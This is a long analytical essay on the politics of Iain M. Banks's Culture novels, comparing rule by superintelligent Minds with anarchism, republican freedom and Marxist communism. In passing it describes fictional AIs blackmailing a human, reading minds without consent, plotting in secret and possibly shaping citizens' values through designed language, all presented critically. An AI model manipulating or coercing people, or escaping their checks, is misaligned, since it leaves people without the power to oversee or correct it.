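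A drone has the same vote as a human and depends just as much on the ship or Hub, but other AIs designed its character. By Banks's account, an AI whose personality turns out badly has to choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile, while a human with similar faults usually just gets complicated games to play. So the Culture is quicker to correct a drone than a human, though they are equal citizens. The drone that blackmailed Gurgeh had far more power over him than one vote would give it, but only because Special Circumstances backed it.

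A ship's Mind can travel anywhere without its passengers' permission. It can turn down their requests, keep secrets from them, and leave the Culture and keep its factories. Other ships can fight it or shame it, though shaming the *Grey Area* didn't stop it from reading people's minds.

If all the Minds agreed on something, nobody else could refuse it or undo it, and perhaps nobody else would find out. Everyone's protection therefore depends on the Minds deciding separately. Suppose a woman wants to leave an Orbital, and each ship that visits has a one in ten chance of agreeing to take her. If the ships decide independently, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of twenty will accept. If they all follow the advice of one committee, with the same one in ten chance of agreeing, her chance stays at 10 per cent however many ships visit.

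### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks jokes that humans and drones aboard a starship rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", which are three different relationships. A passenger chooses the journey and can get off, a pet has an owner who decides what it eats and whether it may breed, and a parasite harms the host it lives on.

"Parasite" is the worst description of the people living on a Culture ship, because a Mind that doesn't want company can ask them to leave, as the *Sleeper Service* did. "Pet" is closer, since many Minds seem to keep people aboard because they enjoy them, but a pet can't vote or move to another owner whenever it likes. "Passenger" fits best, although a passenger on Earth has a ticket and can sue the shipping company, while a guest on a Culture ship depends on the Mind's goodwill.

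A joke about the Culture calls the humans and drones aboard its ships passengers, pets or parasites. According to the overview *The Culture*, the Culture's opponents in the novels seriously claim that its humans are nothing more than pets or parasites, leaving out the kindest term. Since drones are machines too, a Mind differs from everyone else aboard in ability rather than biology.

### No offices and few orders

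Banks says in his essay that beyond a certain level of technology "a degree of anarchy is arguably inevitable and anyway preferable", though he doesn't claim that the Culture is a pure anarchy. His case for calling it anarchic is mainly that nobody holds an office that entitles them to obedience, nobody has to work, fight or stay, and a group that dislikes a decision can take its ship elsewhere.

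He also thinks the Culture can correct some injustices without anyone giving orders. Because people can change sex easily, a society that treated men better than women would soon have too many men, and the imbalance would create pressure for equality. Similarly, if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, everybody would know something was badly wrong with ordinary life.

This is an ingenious test, but it can't show whether it is better to be a human or a Mind, because humans can't become Minds as easily as they can change sex. Human Iterations complains that no human or drone in the novels ever improves itself enough to become a Mind, and considers the division hierarchical for this reason. Banks mentions people who copy their personalities into AIs before they die, but doesn't say that any of these AIs become Minds.

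The same critic admires much about the Culture, including its lack of private property and its efficiency in war, which the critic attributes to letting people act on their own ideas. But the critic objects that the arrangement depends on the Minds' built-in liking for humans. Most anarchists want a society in which nobody is able to rule the others, whereas the Minds could rule the Culture but don't want to.

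### Government by experts

Heath calls the Culture politically anarchist and also says that "a benevolent technocracy" of Minds makes all its important decisions. A technocracy is government by experts. The two descriptions are compatible if anarchy means only that there are no police, courts or taxes. Heath thinks machines have made these unnecessary, and those machines now run everything else.

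Citizens voted on the Idiran War, so it is too strong to say that the Minds make all the important decisions. The comparison with technocrats on Earth also makes the Minds seem more accountable than they are, because no law gives them their jobs. A central banker usually knows more about interest rates than any member of parliament, but parliament can change the law that gives her the job.

One reader of Boris the Brave's post argued that people should be glad to let the Minds decide. If his life depended on beating Kasparov at chess, he wrote, he would let Stockfish, a chess program, choose his moves. He added that a Culture in which humans had the last word couldn't have won the Idiran War. This is a good argument for letting Minds fight battles. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas the Culture's voters had to decide whether peace of mind and other people's freedom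 were worth a war. Skill at chess doesn't help with that decision, and the player can also switch Stockfish off.

Some characters suspect that the Culture wants this form of government for everybody. Heath quotes Beychae, a politician in *Use of Weapons*, who thinks the Culture believes that "every civilization should be run by its machines" and adds that "fewer people want that."

### A way of life that spreads

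Heath explains the Culture's success by how customs spread, which has little to do with whether its Minds are kind. He argues that most societies have customs that suit the way they feed and defend themselves. For example, a society under constant attack admires soldiers, and one with factories values punctuality. In the past, customs often spread because they supported strong institutions, as Roman customs did. But over the last century nearly every country has accepted a market economy and a bureaucratic state. American, Japanese and European customs all support these about equally well, so the only advantage one can have over the others is that it catches on more easily.

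Heath borrows an idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined "meme" for something that copies itself from person to person, such as a tune or a belief. A meme can spread widely without doing people any good, as a chain letter can. In the Culture, machines have solved the practical problems, so customs no longer have to be useful, and those that spread most easily replace the others. A friend of Heath's compared the Culture to the ordinary street dog of Thailand, which dogs of any breed come to resemble after a few generations on the streets.

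Contact spreads these customs, and the work gives otherwise idle citizens a purpose, so they have a strong motive to continue it. Heath concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself" and compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet.

In his essay, Banks contradicts Heath's view that the Culture seeks converts. He writes that the Culture doesn't actively encourage immigration, because that "looks too much like a disguised form of colonialism", and that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature Cultures. Heath could fairly answer that missionaries also deny being colonists, but some events in the stories also count against his view. The *Arbitrary* found a planet of about four billion people in 1977 and left it alone, and Contact spent centuries bribing the Affront without converting them.

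Even if Heath is right about how the Culture spreads, a way of life can be both contagious and good. Anaesthetics spread across the world within a few years of their first public demonstration in 1846, because patients preferred them to being awake during surgery. Heath may have more to say about this, since he explained in *On Iain M. Banks*, published on In Due Course, that his essay was the first half of a longer piece.

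Alan Jacobs takes a similar view of Contact in The New Atlantis. He calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale, and argues that Contact judges other societies mostly by how close they are to the Culture's values. He compares this to President George W. Bush's attempt to spread American democracy by force, though he acknowledges that Banks despised Bush.

Jacobs also compares Special Circumstances to the locked room in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. The comparison is only partly fair, because the factories on Masaq' would still make coats if Special Circumstances closed. Citizens would lose at most the feeling that their comfort served some purpose. Jacobs thinks this loss would be serious, and that "Utopia requires enemies". Yet the Peace faction, which gave up fighting,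 and the AhForgetIt Tendency, which left because the Culture was too earnest, both apparently manage without enemies.

### Whose story it is

Heath also thinks the Minds have left people with nothing serious to do. He cites the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games would be the essential activity of a utopia. Hobbies are fun, Heath says, but you could stop at any time without making a difference, so they can't give meaning to a life. By this test, though, voting on Masaq' is more than a hobby, because the pylons would have gone up unopposed if everyone who cared about the wilderness had stayed at home.

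Yudkowsky makes a different complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* and illustrates it with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children go there to fight a witch, but Aslan, a godlike lion, raises the army and defeats her. The children are "just along for the ride", and Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without the lion. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. He would like humans to grow more intelligent at a pace they enjoy, and then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make.

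He anticipates the objection that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth, and answers that in that case the Minds are a necessary evil. But one of his readers thought people needed the Minds for another reason, to protect them from other people. Conquerors have destroyed many human societies, and a Hub makes it very hard for anyone to become a conqueror.

Yudkowsky's argument also conflates world history with the story of a person's own life. Politicians and generals decided nearly all the large events of a Lyon baker's lifetime, but she is still the main character in her own life. The Minds have taken over the Culture's history in a similar way, and citizens still make their own decisions about marriage or going camping. Yudkowsky could reply that the baker's daughter might become president, while no Culture citizen's daughter will ever be a match for a Hub. This is a real loss,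 although it would matter much more to some people, such as Gurgeh, than to others, such as Yay, who might not mind it at all.

### Suspiciously good behaviour

Boris the Brave goes further and suggests that the Minds have made people who won't notice what they have lost. His main complaint is manipulation. He thinks the citizens live in a "sugar bowl" and are closer to pets than to independent agents. ibobev's summary of his post, *Re-examining Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels as Dystopian AI Governance*, lists "The Culture is a surveillance state" among its quotations, but the sentence doesn't appear in the original.

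Boris the Brave offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that the citizens are too much alike. Gurgeh is considered odd in the Culture because he is competitive and uninterested in other people, but people like him are common on Earth. When Special Circumstances needs someone really ruthless, it has to recruit an outsider. Boris the Brave suspects that the Minds made the citizens alike by altering their genes.

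The second is the birth rate. Nothing obvious prevents a citizen from raising an army of clones who want to raise clone armies of their own. If a group of a million people doubled in number every thirty years, it would outnumber the whole Culture after about 750 years, and the Culture has lasted for nine thousand years. He argues that the Minds either prevent this or have made sure that nobody wants to do it.

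Another possible explanation comes from a reader of Heath's essay, who pointed out that a very fertile group can take over only if its children share its enthusiasm, and on an Orbital they could easily leave and live like everyone else. Another reader replied that the Amish manage to keep most of their children. But Amish children need their parents' farms, which children on an Orbital would not. A group that did keep its children might also have left the Culture, since it has no firm border.

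Boris the Brave's argument about sameness is weaker, because the novels mostly follow agents abroad and describe very few of the thirty trillion people at home. No event in the books confirms his theory about genes, so the theory fails his own test for claims about the Culture. He also had to delete an AI-invented ship from his post after a reader asked about it.

Jacobs has better evidence of manipulation, because the Minds deliberately designed Marain to shape how its speakers think. Experiments have found that language has only modest effects on thought, but in *The Player of Games* the effect on Gurgeh is large enough for a drone to notice. One reader of Boris the Brave's post thought that the drone watched Gurgeh's values partly out of kindness, so that Azad wouldn't change him too much. This may be true, but the drone also needed Gurgeh to win the tournament.

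If the Minds shape what people want, the fact that people seldom leave or complain is weaker evidence that they live well. Every society, however, teaches its children a language and values they did not choose. But parents on Earth grew up with the same language and mostly share their children's limitations, while the Minds designed Marain for people they can out-think.

### Kind masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to criticise the Culture without assuming that anyone there is unhappy or deceived. He belongs to a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) explains freedom as a secure power to make ordinary choices, whatever other people want. A slave lacks this power "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

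Suppose a master lets his slave travel, marry and keep what she earns, and never gives her an order. On Pettit's view she is still unfree, because nobody would stop him if he changed his mind. She will probably also watch his moods and avoid annoying him. As *Digital Domination* (2025) points out, he can control her this way without ever interfering. To be free, she would need what Pettit calls "antipower", some power of her own over those who have power over her.

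The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to real AI in 2023, arguing that even a friendly superintelligent machine would make us its slaves, because it could interfere in our lives without regard to our interests. He wrote that the pets of kind owners "are still pets". Banks was more cheerful. When an interviewer asked him whether gods would really be like the Minds, he answered, "If we're lucky" (quoted in Jacobs 2009). Pettit would presumably say that people aren't free if they have to rely on luck to get kind gods.

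The obvious reply is that a gap in ability amounts to domination only when the weaker person can't call on something that holds the stronger one back. A boxer could easily break his frail neighbor's arm, but the neighbor isn't his slave, because the police would come and the boxer knows it. A patient isn't a slave to a surgeon who knows more medicine than she does, since she can refuse the operation.

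People in the Culture can check a Mind's power by voting, publishing what it has done, appealing to other Minds or leaving. These checks would probably work well against a single bad Hub. They would not work against the Minds as a group, because a machine has to carry out the vote, other Minds have to care about what is published, and a ship has to agree to take anyone who wants to leave.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about real AI, explains why this is hard to fix. If officials dominate people, republicans recommend changing the institution, for example by limiting the officials' powers or replacing them. This works because the public can still monitor, challenge and overrule the officials. But there is no institution to reform when the domination comes from the difference in ability. The paper concludes that Pettit's theory probably needs new work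 before anyone can apply it to a superintelligence.

The philosopher Morgan Luck offers another defence of friendly machines in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*. He argues that if living under the right kind of machine is bad, the reason isn't a loss of freedom. Such a machine would give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere "for the right reasons". This describes a good Hub rather well. But the plotters in *Excession* also thought they had the right reasons, and a republican wants protection from those who are sincerely wrong.

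Pettit's test may also miss part of what bothers people about the Minds. He is replying to Niko Kolodny, who has challenged how much importance republicans give to this kind of freedom. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that many complaints about power are really complaints about having to be somebody's inferior. By this standard, the Culture does better than one might expect. Pettit himself has suggested, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Humans in the novels behave like the Minds' equals, even if they aren't. They tease Minds and argue with them, and the man with the cable cars campaigned for years for a scheme that his Hub disliked.

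### Anarchy above, guardianship below

"Anarchist" describes relations among the Minds fairly well. No Mind has a right to command another, and they restrain one another mostly through reputation and argument. Each can leave with everything it needs, and most could fight back to some extent. The committees in *Excession* had no formal authority over anyone, but other Minds habitually deferred to them, which gave the plotters considerable informal power.

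"Anarchy" is a misleading word for the relationship between Minds and humans. Banks is right that there are few orders and almost no punishments, but humans can't do without the Minds, which could easily do without them. "Dictatorship" isn't right either. Dictators usually try to stop their subjects from leaving, whereas a Hub will arrange transport for people who want to go. Dictatorship also implies a single ruler, and the Culture has a great many Minds that quarrel with each other.

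The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for rule by people whose knowledge and virtue supposedly make them especially fit to govern. This term describes the Culture better, if we add that its guardians hold votes and let people leave. It also covers drones when no Mind is backing them.

Citizens might be able to change the arrangement without a revolution. The residents of an Orbital could vote to replace their Hub, and a decent Hub would presumably step down. Banks doesn't say in his essay what would happen if one refused. The residents would have some of the antipower that Pettit thinks freedom requires if the other Minds removed the Hub because of the vote. If the Minds first discussed whether the residents had voted wisely, they would still be guardians.

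## The Culture compared with anarchist communism and Marx's higher phase

Karl Marx and Peter Kropotkin both expected working people to run a communist society themselves, without guardians. Neither had in mind anything like the Soviet Union, whose rulers called it socialist and did not claim that it had reached communism, as Baker notes in *What is Communism?* (2025). Banks jokingly called the Culture's people "commies", and in *Consider Phlebas* an enemy sees them as a "communist utopia". Whether the Culture is communist depends on whose definition of communism one uses.

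### Certificates first, free goods later

Marx wrote little about how communism would work. His best-known outline is in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), his notes on a draft programme for the German socialist party. It begins with a society that has just left capitalism, in which the workers own the land and factories in common. Each worker gets a certificate for the hours they have worked, minus a share for new machinery, schools, hospitals and people who can't work, and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. A worker who works forty hours and has ten deducted gets goods that took thirty hours to make.

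Marx considered this an advance on capitalism but still unfair. A strong worker earns more than a weak one, and a worker with four children has to support more people on the same certificate than a worker with none. In a "higher phase", society would stop measuring work and adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" First, people would have to stop spending their lives in one narrow job, and the division between mental and manual work would have to disappear. Work would have to become "not only a means of life but life's prime want". Wealth would also have to become abundant as people developed their abilities.

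The Culture meets people's needs in the broad sense that Marx intended. Baker explains that Marx counted anything a person felt driven to want as a need, so living by the sea is a need as well as drinking water. The Culture also does without labour certificates. Marx denied that these were money, because they wouldn't circulate, and compared them to theatre tickets. But tickets can circulate too, as they did on Masaq' when people traded them for a concert.

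### Firewood and timber

The Russian anarchist Kropotkin, in *The Conquest of Bread* (1892), wanted to share goods freely from the first days of a revolution. He rejected certificates because he thought nobody could work out how much one person's labour had contributed. Earlier in the book, he points out that the English cotton industry owed something to the Italians who died of cholera while digging the Suez Canal.

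Kropotkin based his rule for distributing goods on villages that still had common land. Villagers gathered as much firewood as they liked because it was plentiful, but shared out the large timber trees, which were scarce. He proposed "no stint or limit" to whatever a community has in abundance, and equal shares of whatever runs short. People with the greatest need would come first, so if a city had only five brace of partridge and one case of sherry, they should go to the sick.

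Kropotkin wanted free agreement to replace government. His examples include the international postal union, whose members carried one another's letters without a common parliament. Delegates to such a body return home with a proposal, which the people who sent them may reject. Within a community, he expected habit and people's need for each other's help to replace law.

Much of this closely resembles the Culture. Kropotkin describes a laboratory in St Petersburg that gave inventors a bench, a lathe and tools for as long as they liked. What they did there was their own affair. "Invent a flying machine, or invent nothing," he writes. The Hub on Masaq' made much the same offer to a man who wanted cable cars.

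The match is poorer for scarce things. Nobody seems to have proposed giving the seats at Ziller's concert to those who needed them most, and it would be hard to say who they were. Equal shares wouldn't help either, because with a hundred thousand seats and fifty billion people, each person would get about a fiftieth of a second of a three-hour concert. Kropotkin devised his rule mainly for food, and need is much easier to judge for food than for music.

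The American anarchist Murray Bookchin updated this tradition in his essay collection *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971). He thought that shortages had always given rulers an excuse to rule, and that modern machines could now end them. He thought a post-scarcity society also needed its people to govern themselves face to face, in communities small enough for everyone to take part, with technology on a human scale. An Orbital has room for many small communities, and the cable-car vote began in one neighbourhood, but a Mind is not technology on a human scale.

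### Six features

Ivana Damnjanović compares the Culture with Marx's vision of communism more systematically, using six features that the political theorist Bertell Ollman drew from Marx's scattered remarks. In *Marx' vision av kommunismen* (1977), the Swedish translation of his essay, Ollman compares piecing together these remarks to doing a jigsaw with missing pieces. Marx once planned to describe communism in the last volume of his work on economics, but never wrote it.

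Damnjanović finds that the Culture has every feature except the second. The table's last column adds a difficulty from Banks's stories or his essay.

| Feature of communism | Damnjanović's verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People can and do perform many kinds of work | Fits | Only Minds can do some of it |
| Activity with and for others is the main aim in life | Doesn't fit | Contact's good works |
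| There is no private property | Fits | A few people have their own starships |
| People control nature through knowledge | Fits | The Minds have most of the knowledge |
| There is no state and no coercion | Fits | Slap-drones |
| Divisions such as nation, race, class and occupation have gone | Fits | Humans don't become Minds |

The first feature is the most convincing match. Marx and Engels imagined someone who could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner, without being a hunter, fisherman or critic. Damnjanović compares this with a man in *Use of Weapons* who usually studies alien religions but also cleans tables. He explains that his research never ends, but "when you clean a table you clean a table". On property, she cites Marx's remark that private ownership of the globe would one day seem as absurd as owning another person. Gurgeh finds the idea just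 as strange when Hamin asks whether he could have his own planet.

Marx wanted to end the division between mental and physical work. The Culture has partly replaced it with a division between people and Minds, since a scholar who can clean tables still can't do the work of a Hub Mind. William Gillis, in his 2008 critique on Human Iterations, finds it worse that people don't seem bothered by this. He complains that citizens rarely try to learn how to make complicated things themselves and rely entirely on the Minds.

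### Doing things for others

Damnjanović thinks the Culture is too individualistic to have the second feature, but Contact's good works abroad sound rather like activity for others.

Notes that Marx made in 1844 offer a way to test this. Kandiyali's *What Makes Communism Possible?* quotes a passage in which Marx lists what people would gain if they produced things in a truly human way. Producers would enjoy the work, see their own character in the result, and know that they had met somebody's need. The people who used their products would recognise the producers as part of what made their own lives complete.

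The woman in *Use of Weapons* who builds starships for fun enjoys her work, but she has less reason to feel needed, since the passengers would have got their ship without her. An agent who prevented a famine on a poor planet could feel needed, because people would otherwise have starved. But Special Circumstances usually works in secret, so the people it helps can't recognise what it has done for them. The Chelgrians did learn who had interfered in their society, and some of them wanted revenge. Helping other societies therefore provides only part of what Marx described, and only for the few citizens who do it.

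Kandiyali uses the passage to answer the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who asked what would allow people to work as they pleased and still have what they needed. Cohen thought Marx relied on a "technological fix", in which there is enough of everything that it doesn't matter whether anyone wants what you make. Cohen rejected this because the Earth could never supply so much. The Culture is very close to the society Cohen thought Marx had in mind, except that Banks gives it a galaxy's raw materials to build with.

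Kandiyali has two other objections that don't depend on how much raw material there is. The first, from John Rawls, is that it would be undesirable to live without ever having to consider other people's claims. The second is that abundant goods don't remove the need to care for children and sick people, work that women have mostly done.

The Culture does fairly well on both. The man with the cable cars had to deal with other people's claims for years. Children still need care, and relatives probably provide much of it, so many people must know what it is like to be needed. Damnjanović is probably right that most people there don't live mainly for others, but the clearest exceptions may be parents rather than Contact agents.

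### Who the producers are

Ollman's six features don't cover who runs production, which mattered a great deal to Marx. An essay in Monthly Review (2005) describes Marx's communism as production that "the producers and communities themselves" plan and carry out, without wages, markets or a state. Baker connects this with freedom, since on her reading Marx thought people were free in an activity only if they directed it themselves. Damnjanović mentions that AIs coordinate the Culture, but she doesn't count this against the match.

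In one sense the Culture passes this test too. The Minds do most of the planning and supervising, so if they are the producers, the producers are in charge. Most humans would then resemble the people unable to work, for whom Marx set aside part of the product, though he almost certainly didn't expect that group to include nearly everybody.

Marx also explains why it matters who controls the factories. He writes that someone who owns nothing but the ability to work can work, and therefore live, only with the owners' permission. A human on an Orbital depends on the Hub in a similar way and has even less to bargain with, because the factories would carry on as usual if every human on Masaq' went on strike. The Hub doesn't exploit them in Marx's sense, though, because it takes none of their labour.

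Marx might have accepted this dependence in exchange for leisure. In a passage from *Capital* that Baker quotes, he writes that true freedom begins only beyond the work people have to do, and that a shorter working day is the first requirement. The Culture has eliminated compulsory work, which Damnjanović says even Marx didn't consider possible. Zilbersheid, in *The Abolition of Labour in Marx's Teachings*, argues that Marx wanted to abolish labour itself, in the sense that people would still produce things, but in a new way that was no longer alien to them. The starship builder works like that, but in the factories under the mountains, machines have replaced human labour.

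### A ship without a captain

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels doubted that any large enterprise could do without command. In "On Authority", a short article he wrote against the anarchists in the early 1870s, he describes a cotton mill where everyone has to keep the same hours as the steam engine, whoever owns the mill. His other example is a ship at sea, where in a moment of danger everyone's life depends on immediate obedience to one person. Some anarchists had told him that this wasn't authority, only a task that the others had entrusted to someone, but Engels replied that they had only changed its name.

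Damnjanović quotes a conversation in *Use of Weapons* in which Sma's companion reminds her that, rather than orders, they have "agreed-on courses of action".

The Culture's ships and factories can run without workers, so nobody has to obey a captain or keep the same hours as a factory's machines. Banks avoids Engels's problem this way, but he doesn't show that Engels was wrong about people who have to work together. Engels's sailors also had some power over their captain, who couldn't sail without them, and they lose it when a Mind can run the ship alone.

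Engels expected the state to disappear under communism. But in a letter of March 1875, written while he and Marx were attacking the German programme, he said the first condition of all liberty was that any citizen could take an official to an ordinary court. He was writing about the states of his own time, but the Culture has no court that could hear a complaint against a Hub, which has more power over daily life than any official Engels knew.

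### Government by the learned

Mikhail Bakunin, Marx's chief anarchist opponent, warned against rule by the cleverest. In *God and the State*, written in 1871, he imagines an academy of the best scientists making a country's laws purely out of love of truth. He argues that some of the laws would be wrong because human science is always incomplete, and that power would corrupt the scientists, who would end up keeping the public stupid so that it still needed them. Even if the laws were excellent, he adds, people who obeyed them out of reverence, without understanding the reasons for them, would be living like animals.

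The first two objections mostly don't apply to the Minds. They know far more than any academy, though the Chelgrian war shows they don't know enough. They don't seem to keep people stupid, and anyone can use a Hub as a library. But the last objection applies more strongly to Minds than to scientists. A citizen can study chemistry until she understands a chemist's reasons, but no amount of study will let her follow everything a Mind thinks.

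Bakunin was willing to rely on experts. He wrote that he deferred to the bootmaker about boots, but on important questions he consulted several experts, compared their opinions and decided for himself. A citizen of the Culture can consult several Minds in the same way. She can judge everyday results without expertise, such as whether her boots fit, her house is warm and her Hub is polite. She would have found it harder to check the Minds' reasons for fighting the Idirans, because the proof took centuries.

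Kropotkin was willing to let "scientific" theorists explain their ideas during a revolution, provided they had "no authority, no power!" The Minds meet the first half of this condition, since they have no formal authority over anyone, but they have enormous power.

### Revolution or departure

Marx and the anarchists disagreed about how to reach communism and who should lead the way. As Baker explains, Marx wanted the workers to set up their own state and use it to take property from the capitalists. This state would wither away once classes had disappeared. The anarchists wanted to abolish capitalism and the state together, and to rely on workplace and community associations and workers' militias.

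Kropotkin thought that earlier French revolutions had failed because their leaders discussed constitutions while the people starved. He wanted volunteers to list all the food in a rebel city's shops and warehouses within a day, and to publish the results by the end of the next. The city would get more food by offering tools and clothes to peasants, who had no use for worthless paper money.

The Culture's founders left in ships and habitats, along with AIs, so they didn't have to take over a city. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels mocked socialists with a similar plan, who hoped to set up model colonies such as a "Little Icaria". The name came from Étienne Cabet's novel about an ideal country. His followers sailed to America, also in 1848, but their settlements stayed small and kept splitting up. The Culture's founders succeeded with much the same plan because they had far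 better machines and more room to get away.

Banks and Marx both thought capitalism would develop the machines that communism needed. But Marx thought the workers would then have to take those machines from their owners. Banks's plan was for people to leave by ship, so anyone who couldn't get one would still be living under landlords.

Contact tries to help people on other worlds without starting anarchist revolutions. Gillis, in Human Iterations, notes that its agents mostly settle for gradual reform, in which generals replace kings and presidents replace generals. He finds this "almost marxist" because it assumes that societies must pass through fixed stages, and he wonders why peasants need such long preparation. Some of these worlds have anarchists of their own, and people on Earth have arguably lived in anarchist societies without advanced technology. Kropotkin would have agreed, since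 he estimated that two hundred million Europeans, more than half the population, still shared their woods and pastures in the way he recommended.

### Closer to Kropotkin, apart from the Minds

Like anarchist communism and Marx's higher phase, the Culture has common property and no money. It is closer to Kropotkin in sharing plentiful goods without recording who has worked. He wanted this from the start, whereas Marx expected it only after a period of labour certificates. Free agreement between ships and habitats is also Kropotkin's idea. The varied, leisured lives of the Culture's people are closer to Marx's vision, though work has become "life's prime want" only for enthusiasts like the starship builder.

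The slap-drones, the trade in concert tickets and the Minds don't belong to either tradition. Marx wanted the producers to control production. Kropotkin trusted ordinary people to organise themselves, and claimed that, if left alone, they could have Paris's food supply running smoothly within ten days. On an Orbital, a Mind runs production and supply, so the inhabitants don't have to organise either.
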